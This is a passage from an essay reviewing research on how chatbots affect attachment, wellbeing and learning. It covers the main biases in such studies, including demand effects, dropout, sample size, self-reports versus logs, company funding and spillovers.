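Sadness is therefore reasonable evidence of attachment but weak evidence of dependence. A better test of wanting would be to give all participants free access for a month after the trial and record who came back. If people kept returning to a chatbot they no longer enjoyed, after saying they meant to stop, that would be much closer to what addiction researchers mean by dependence.

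### Whether a chatbot that knows you creates more attachment

Kirk and colleagues found that a chatbot's memory made little difference to attachment, although many people expect a chatbot that remembers their lives to be harder to give up. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this more directly in *Tailored to you* (2026). They had people discuss their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes on five consecutive days, and analysed data from the 992 who finished. One group's chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another's had a profile from a long questionnaire about the person's life, and a third's had no information about them.

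Participants noticed the personalisation, but it didn't make them feel closer to the chatbot. Closeness rose by an average of 0.15 points a day and ended at about the same level in all three groups. People also found the chatbot more competent and useful as the days passed, whatever information it had about them. Like Fang and colleagues' trial, the study had no group without a chatbot, so part of the change may come from participants getting used to the study.

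The chatbot's memory may have affected how much people revealed. The researchers counted personal details in the messages and found that disclosure rose over the week in every group, and rose faster when the chatbot had memory. Participants' own ratings of how much they had disclosed showed no such difference, so people may not notice themselves opening up. The count was an exploratory analysis, and the result needs to be replicated.

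Personalisation initially made people less willing to take the chatbot's advice. This was also true of the memory group on the first day, when the chatbot had nothing to remember yet. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that the instructions to personalise its replies changed the chatbot's manner.

The growing closeness in Akbulut and colleagues' trial seems to conflict with Kirk and colleagues' finding that people felt less understood as the weeks went by. Both findings could be right if a bond grows in the first few days and then weakens. Kirk and colleagues first asked about the bond at the end of week one, and Akbulut and colleagues' trial was shorter than that.

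### Measuring emotional use from chat logs

Questionnaires depend on what people notice and admit about themselves. Phang and colleagues looked for signs of attachment in ChatGPT conversations instead. They used 25 automated classifiers, each a single question that a language model answered with yes, no or unsure.

The classifiers work in two stages. First, five of them check a whole conversation for broad themes: loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and possible dependence. If a theme is present, the system checks for more specific behavior related to it, such as the user seeking support or expressing affection. Most conversations contain nothing emotional, so skipping the second stage for them saves a great deal of computing.

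Published accounts of the study give different totals. The paper reports 36 million classifications of over 3 million conversations, or about 12 per conversation. This is plausible because every conversation gets the five broad checks and only some get the other twenty. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) refers to "nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions". This is probably the number of classifications rounded up, since it can't be the number of conversations. The abstract by Phang and colleagues on the MIT Media Lab's website gives over 4 million conversations, not 3 million. The paper doesn't explain this difference, which may come from an earlier draft but would not affect the conclusions.

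The researchers focused on Advanced Voice Mode, in which people speak with ChatGPT. They compared anyone who was among its 1,000 heaviest users on any day of the study with randomly chosen voice users. Among about 6,000 heavy users who mostly spoke English, the majority rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. Because these were unusually heavy users, the proportion of all ChatGPT users who regularly trigger the classifiers is probably much smaller.

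A pop-up survey of 4,076 users helped check what the classifiers detect. Users who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend triggered the classifiers more often. But only around 400 people had both survey answers and enough English conversations to compare, and users chose whether to respond.

Logs can also make a feature's emotional effect look larger than it is. In everyday use, voice conversations triggered most classifiers three to ten times as often as typed ones. In the parallel trial, which randomly assigned people to speak or type, voice users didn't clearly show more emotional cues. The difference in everyday use probably arises because people who want an emotional conversation choose to speak.

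Even a perfect classifier would detect emotional language rather than dependence. It could flag someone who thanks ChatGPT warmly every day but would be happy to go without it, and miss someone who can't make a decision without asking it but writes only dry questions. Phang and colleagues also followed heavy users over time and found that a small number became more emotional in their conversations. They couldn't tell whether ChatGPT had encouraged this or something had happened in those people's lives.

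### When a companion disappears

Most definitions of dependence include distress at losing a chatbot, which researchers can study when a company changes or withdraws one. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) collects 30 cases between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company changed or ended its users' relationships with an AI. For example, Replika removed erotic role-play, the companion app Soulmate closed, and OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it released GPT-5. The paper cites an earlier study of 58 Soulmate users, which found that many described the closure as a death and tried to recreate their companion elsewhere.

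For 19 of these events, the researchers had enough data to study what people posted on Reddit. They ran classifiers over 7.1 million posts and comments from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. Their model asks whether the level of distress jumped on the day of the change:

expected distress = usual level + existing trend + changes in unrelated forums + jump at the disruption + change in trend afterwards

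The unrelated forums were about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. They help remove the effect of events that upset everyone at once, such as bad news or a holiday.

After an average disruption, the odds of a post expressing anxiety rose by 10%, stress by 6% and suicidal thoughts by 12%. These increases are relative, so if 2% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before, about 2.2% would afterwards. The 95% interval for suicidal thoughts runs from a fall of about 1% to a rise of about 25%, so that increase is uncertain and there may have been none.

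Stress began to subside after the initial jump. Suicidal expression increased more when people lost something they had used to maintain the relationship, such as a particular model or a form of intimacy, than when the change was only inconvenient. Loneliness rose more when the company offered no help with the transition, such as a way to export conversations. With only 19 events and four features to compare, one or two unusual cases could strongly influence these last two patterns.

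The choice of events probably exaggerates the average effect, because the researchers included a change only if users lost access altogether or there was a documented negative reaction to it.

Public posts, written without prompting from researchers, can show when a community becomes distressed, but not how many users were affected, because people who weren't bothered had little reason to post. The mix of people posting may also change. If angry newcomers join while contented regulars stop posting, the proportion of distressed posts could rise without any individual feeling worse.

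Software can also misclassify the posts. A classifier trained on posts by people in crisis may flag someone who writes that a company "killed" their AI companion. Even an accurate count of suicidal language doesn't measure how many people attempted suicide or received a diagnosis.

Distress after losing an AI companion doesn't prove that the relationship was unhealthy, since people also grieve when they lose a friend. The results for people who lost a companion overnight don't conflict with those of Zhao and colleagues' deactivation study, because its participants mostly used AI for work and knew when they would get it back.

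A company planning to retire a popular model could learn much more about what dependence questionnaires measure by surveying its users a month before the announcement and again several months after the model is gone. If high scores predicted lasting trouble with sleep, work or relationships, the questionnaires would be measuring something that matters. If high scores predicted only a few days of sadness, critics would have a good case that the questionnaires mostly measure attachment.

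## What distorts the results, whatever the outcome studied

Experiments on chatbots usually pay people to use one for between ten minutes and a few weeks. Researchers disagree about how much these experiments can show about a society where people use chatbots unpaid for years. Velez and colleagues argue that survey experiments probably overstate the threat AI persuasion poses to democracies. Hackenburg and colleagues, who ran some of the largest of these experiments, partly agree. They wrote that it was unclear whether people would keep up long, demanding political discussions with an AI outside a survey.

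Some errors in these studies make effects look too large and others make them look too small, so a reader can't correct for them by assuming that every effect is a little smaller than reported.

### Participants who guess the purpose

People who talk to a chatbot know they are doing so and usually notice if it argues with them, whereas patients in a drug trial usually can't tell a placebo from the real pill. People in chatbot studies may therefore give the answers they think the researchers want. This demand effect tends to exaggerate whatever result the researchers seem to expect. In the deactivation study, for example, daily questions about whom people had met gave them a hint of the expected result.

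*Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites some reassuring evidence from Mummolo and Peterson (2019), who found in a test with over 12,000 people that telling participants the hypothesis didn't change the measured effects. But most survey experiments require little effort from participants, and someone who has just gone two weeks without AI may care more about what the study finds.

People also misreport things to look good. *The Social Desirability Atlas* warns that this can distort the effects experiments measure, and that some common remedies confuse people or make a question seem more sensitive. If a month with a companion chatbot made people less ashamed to admit they were lonely, their loneliness scores would rise even if they felt no lonelier.

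Researchers can disguise a study's purpose, ask participants afterwards what they thought it was, and measure behaviour as well as opinions. A comparison group that answers the same questions also helps. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, surveyed students in classes that used AI tools. Sixteen times as many students thought the tools had improved the course as thought they had made it worse, but the official course evaluations were no better than in classes without the tools.

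### People who drop out

Dropout can bias a result in either direction, depending on who leaves. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) tested Medly, an AI science tutor, with 929 English pupils. After four weeks, pupils with Medly scored 0.33 SD higher than a control group who revised in their own way. But 33.2% of the control group missed the final test, compared with 27.7% of the Medly group.

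Lee bounds estimate how much this could matter. Of the pupils assigned to each group, 72.3% stayed with Medly and 66.8% stayed in the control group. The extra 5.5 percentage points, or 7.6% of those who stayed with Medly, might have left if they had been in the control group. Assuming scores follow a bell curve, removing those pupils would cut the gain to about 0.17 SD if they were the Medly group's highest scorers, and raise it to about 0.49 SD if they were its lowest. The usual margin of error around the lower figure only just excludes zero. The method assumes that Medly never caused anyone to leave who would otherwise have stayed.

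Equal dropout rates are more reassuring than unequal ones, but the groups could still lose different kinds of people. Velez and colleagues kept 81% of every group and found no sign that the people who stayed differed between groups. Paying well for the final survey and following up with people who miss it both help reduce dropout.

### Control groups that use AI anyway

Some people in control groups use AI even when told not to, as Shen and Tamkin found in their pilot studies, and this usually shrinks the measured effect. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) estimates that 13% of a control group did this during an online task. The researchers found direct evidence for 6% of participants. Another 7% left the page and had a sudden jump in the length of their answer. Some people in the other group never used the AI they had, so the real difference in use was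 about 70 percentage points:

measured effect = 0.70 × effect of using AI

An effect of 0.30 SD would therefore appear as 0.21 SD. The smaller figure is the right estimate of the effect of offering AI to people who can also get it elsewhere, but it understates the effect of using AI compared with using none.

Supervision reduces the problem. Contractor and Reyes also had software periodically capture what students were writing, to catch large blocks of text that appeared suddenly. However, closer monitoring makes the setting less like studying alone at home.

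The opposite failure, when people don't use the AI they are given, can also make a result hard to interpret. Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, reports that only 15% of students in the Maryland trial used the tutor. If the 0.37 SD fall in grades came entirely from their use of it, those students would have lost about 2.5 SD on average (0.37 ÷ 0.15). Even if the 15% includes the control group, so that about 30% of students with access used the tutor, the average loss would be over 1.2 SD. Both figures are implausibly large, so much of the fall probably came from something else, such as changes in teaching or chance differences between the 30 instructors.

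### Paid use and chosen use

Paying people to use a chatbot makes them use it more and brings in people who would never have opened it. In persuasion studies, this probably makes effects look larger than they would be in society. An example is the experiment by Velez and colleagues, who paid participants $4 for each week in which they had ten conversations. In companionship studies, payment could make benefits look too small, since many participants may not want a companion.

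One remedy is to invite a random group of people to use the AI and let everyone choose whether to use it. J-PAL's *Guiding College Students' AI use Improves Learning* describes a trial in a Chilean econometrics course, in which a random group of students received three emails introducing an AI assistant before an exam. The emails increased use of the assistant but not academic performance.

This kind of trial needs far more participants. If an invitation raises use by 20 percentage points, the average effect across everyone invited is a fifth of the effect on those who start using AI because of it. Detecting an effect a fifth as large takes 25 times as many participants. The Chilean course had about 300 students, so the lack of improvement is weak evidence about whether the assistant helped the students who used it.

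### How many people a trial needs

The required sample depends on the size of the effect. With n people in each of two groups, and scores measured in SDs, the standard error of the difference is √(2 ÷ n). To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect d at the usual 5% level, d must be about 2.8 standard errors:

n = 2 × 2.8² ÷ d² ≈ 16 ÷ d²

The table uses the more exact figure of 15.7. The last column assumes that participants' earlier answers explain 80% of the variation in their final ones.

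| True effect (SD) | People per group | People per group, adjusting for earlier answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 120 | 24 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 310 |
| 0.034 | 13,600 | 2,700 |

The first and last rows show the effects Velez and colleagues found for one open conversation and for eight weeks of hidden argument. The effect of the hidden argument is about a tenth as large, so detecting it takes over a hundred times as many people.

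If participants' earlier answers explain a share R² of the variation in their final answers, adjusting for them reduces the required sample to (1 − R²) times its original size. Velez and colleagues adjusted mainly for six earlier answers about basic income. Their standard error was 0.018 SD and would have been about 0.040 SD without adjustment, which implies an R² of roughly 0.8. Even so, with groups of about 1,150 and 1,400 people, they had only about a 50% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.034 SD with an ordinary two-sided test.

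Asking people the same questions several times is usually much cheaper than recruiting five times as many people. Repeated questioning helps less in studies of learning, because there is no good equivalent test to give people before they learn about an unfamiliar topic.

Many studies are far too small to show that AI has no effect. UMass Amherst's *One Class Used AI, One Didn't. Their Exam Scores Were the Same* describes two sections of an economics course, one of which had 29 students and used AI. Even if a lottery had placed 29 students in each section, the study would have missed a true effect of 0.2 SD about 88% of the time. It would also find no significant difference 95% of the time if AI truly did nothing. Someone who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should therefore become only 52% confident that AI does nothing:

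0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.88) = 0.52

With about 390 students in each group, the same null result would raise that confidence to 83%.

Small studies are common in this field. Fan cites a review of 56 studies, only 21% of which had enough participants to meet a minimum standard. Fan also cites another review that found signs of substantial publication bias, which tends to inflate published effects.

### Many outcomes tested at once

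Testing many outcomes usually makes AI's effects, good or bad, look larger than they are. With 20 unrelated outcomes and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. This matters for the Flourish trial, which had six borderline results.

Researchers who run several tests can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence from each one. The Holm method multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. When Velez and colleagues applied it to participants' ratings of their platform, one p-value rose from about 0.006 to 0.049. Such corrections make a study more likely to miss real effects, so naming one main outcome in advance is often better.

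Readers also need to see the predictions that failed. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), about AI that promotes sponsored products, has a table listing every preregistered prediction beside its result. The first prediction was that people in all three conditions would choose sponsored products more often than the 20% expected by chance. In one condition they did so 22.4% of the time, a difference chance could easily explain, and the table marks the prediction as only partly supported.

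### What people report and what logs show

Many studies of heavy AI use rely on people's own reports of how much they use it. PsyPost's *Most people rarely use AI* describes research that instead checked browsing histories, covering more than 14 million website visits. The correlation between reported and recorded AI use was only 0.33, according to an extract in beSpacific's *AI is not popular, and AI users are unpleasant asshats*.

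If people's errors in reporting their AI use were random, relying on these self-reports would make the links between AI use and other things look weaker than they are. For example, a true correlation of 0.30 between AI use and loneliness would appear as about 0.10 (0.30 × 0.33). The self-reports may be more accurate than the 0.33 suggests, because the browsing histories came only from Chrome on desktop computers, so someone who used ChatGPT all day on a phone would have looked like a non-user.

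Errors caused by embarrassment are systematic. *Underreporting of AI use* surveyed 338 university students. About 60% said they used AI, but respondents estimated that about 90% of their peers did, according to the University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?* The researchers attribute the gap to shame, and other students, when asked to explain it, also suggested shame. KQED points out that students may instead overestimate their peers' use, and the survey doesn't show which explanation is right.

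People also misjudge what they use AI for. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared 52 people's answers about how they use AI for subjective personal questions, such as whether to leave a job, with about 140,000 messages from their own chat histories. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent kind of request. Participants tended to overestimate how often they asked for help thinking something through, and to underestimate how often they asked AI to judge or decide for them. Some may have interpreted the categories differently from how the software applied them when sorting their messages, though 92% agreed afterwards that its report was accurate.

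People's predictions of their own AI use are also unreliable. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people expected to use AI on 33% of a set of simple tasks, but the actual rate was 47%.

*Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, a TU Delft thesis, is more positive about surveys, concluding that they give a workable estimate of how much people use ChatGPT, while logs are better for studying what they do with it. However, the thesis compared groups rather than linking each person's answers to their logs. A group's average can be about right even if many of its members misreport their use, so surveys may be adequate for tracking national trends but not for identifying heavy users.

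Logs are also incomplete. Pew Research Center's (2025) browsing records could miss work devices and left out apps. Cernat et al. (2024), in *Estimating Measurement Quality in Digital Trace Data and Surveys*, warn against assuming that such records are always better than surveys. People who agree to share logs may also be unusual. In Zhang and colleagues' study of Character.AI users, the 237 who donated their chats disclosed more to chatbots and had lower wellbeing than the rest, so the donated chats probably contain more distress than typical ones.

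People who donate their data don't always differ much from those who don't. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) compared 425 people who shared their records from the survey website Prolific with 342 who didn't, and found little difference in how much they used ChatGPT. But all of them were established ChatGPT users from an earlier stage of the research, so the comparison can't show how donors differ from people who would refuse at the outset.

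### Company funding and access to data

AI companies own the most detailed logs and sometimes pay for the research. This probably biases the published evidence in their favour, even if every result is honest, because a company can choose which questions researchers may ask, which trials to support and which findings to advertise. For example, OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) announces students' gains from ChatGPT, based on the Bocconi trial, in which those students never took a test without it.

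A developer's involvement in a study doesn't guarantee a favourable result. OpenAI helped pay for the deactivation study, and the University of Maryland reported that grades fell with its own tutor. According to Palmer, the university is still holding off on releasing the tutor more widely. Outsiders can't see how many studies companies declined to support or publish.

Companies could reduce suspicion by agreeing in advance that researchers may publish whatever they find. Independent analysts could run the preregistered code on the company's servers to check the results without reading private conversations. Disclosing who funded a study is useful, but it doesn't let anyone check an analysis of data that only the company holds.

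### Models that change before publication

A new paper may describe a chatbot that few people still use. The mathematics experiment in Turkey took place in autumn 2023 and appeared in a journal in 2025. Contractor and Reyes tested GPT-4o in spring 2025 and released their paper in July 2026. By August 2026, Cheng and colleagues were running an experiment with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

This could bias the results in either direction. A more accurate chatbot can explain a topic better, but students also have more reason to copy its answers. Longer studies don't solve the problem, because if harm takes two years to build up, as it may have in the Chinese county, the results of any trial long enough to detect it will be about an old model.

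Harrison and colleagues call AI a "moving intervention". They say the software can change quickly, while functions such as adaptive practice and feedback are more stable, and the teaching aim may be more stable still. Results that depend mainly on people should last longest. For example, pupils who stop practising will probably learn less, whichever model does their homework. The exact size of an effect, such as a loss of 17%, is much less likely to hold for the next model.

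Testing a variety of tools in one study also makes the average result depend less on any one product. In the trial by Li and colleagues, instructors designed their own tools, which the researchers sorted into 33 types, though the trial can't show which type works best. Results from one population may not apply to another. GESIS's *Digital Technologies and Sampling* (2025) found that estimates of ChatGPT use and attitudes to AI in Germany depended on how researchers had recruited the sample.

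Harrison and colleagues suggest running short trials repeatedly as a product changes and combining the results. This should give a good estimate of the average effect across versions, but it is a slow way to learn whether a new version is better than the last. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.1 SD, researchers would need about 3,100 people in each of four groups, two for each version.

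### Effects that appear when everyone uses AI

A trial compares people with AI to people without it, so anything that affects both groups equally cancels out. Suppose that using AI for homework lowers a pupil's exam score by 1 point. Suppose also that once most pupils use it, teachers set less homework, which lowers every pupil's score by 2 points. If researchers gave AI to a random half of the pupils in such a school, they would measure a loss of 1 point, even though pupils with AI scored 3 points lower than they would have before it existed.

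Teachers might also respond in ways that help. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost* cites AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's argument that schools should move most grading into the classroom because they can no longer rely on homework to show what pupils know. If pupils then studied harder for supervised tests, even those who never used AI would learn more. A trial within one school would not detect this benefit either.

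Norms can spread in the same way. Alex Kale, one of the University of Chicago researchers, says students feel they must use AI to keep up, partly because they think nearly everyone else does. Giving AI to a few more students in a trial wouldn't change that belief.

Other people's chatbot use can also change how much help or company someone gets. In the trial by Li and colleagues, one instructor noticed fewer students coming to office hours, which would leave the instructor more time for those who still came. If someone's friends start confiding in chatbots and phone less often, that person may become lonelier without ever using a chatbot.

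### Trials of whole groups, panels and companies

Researchers have several ways to deal with these problems, and each introduces a difficulty of its own.

| Design | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Randomising whole classes or towns | Includes effects on people who don't use AI | Needs many groups as well as many people |
| Staggered rollout | Everyone eventually gets the tool | The control group disappears |
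| Standing panel linked to logs | Follows slow changes without relying on memory | People still choose how much to use AI |
| Trial run with a company | Very large samples in ordinary use | The company controls access |

Li and colleagues combined the first two designs. They randomly assigned 55 classes, with 7,200 students in total, to introduce AI tools immediately or one term later. Scores on supervised exams without AI rose by 0.32 SD, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.06 to 0.59. A trial that randomized individual students could have been as precise with about 240 students.

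The trial also excluded classes whose curriculum or exams changed meaningfully during the study. This keeps scores comparable, but it leaves out any effect AI has by leading instructors to redesign their courses. Because the control classes waited only one term, they can't serve as a comparison for effects that take years to appear.

Assigning whole towns would capture more of the effects, including changes among friends and employers, but it would be even more expensive. Suppose researchers assigned 40 towns with 1,000 participants in each, and differences between towns accounted for only 1% of the variation in loneliness. The 40,000 participants would provide about as much information as 3,600 people assigned individually. It would also be hard to keep ChatGPT out of the control towns, so a realistic trial would have to offer something extra in the treatment towns, such as free access to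 an AI tutor.

Standing panels already exist, including one run by GESIS that links German survey answers to records of online behaviour. In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) used browsing data from the measurement company Comscore to study what people do online after they adopt AI. Fan proposes linking people's AI logs, with their consent, to tests they take without AI. Researchers could also study cause by inviting a random subset of panel members to use AI differently.

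AI companies could run the largest trials. Detecting an effect of 0.034 SD without any adjustment would take about 27,000 people, less than 0.003% of a billion users. A company could also introduce a new feature in randomly chosen regions first, so that the results include some of the effects on users' friends and classmates. But the company can't tell from its logs whether users phone their friends or pass their exams. An independent panel in the same regions could measure those outcomes, both for users and for people who don't use the product.
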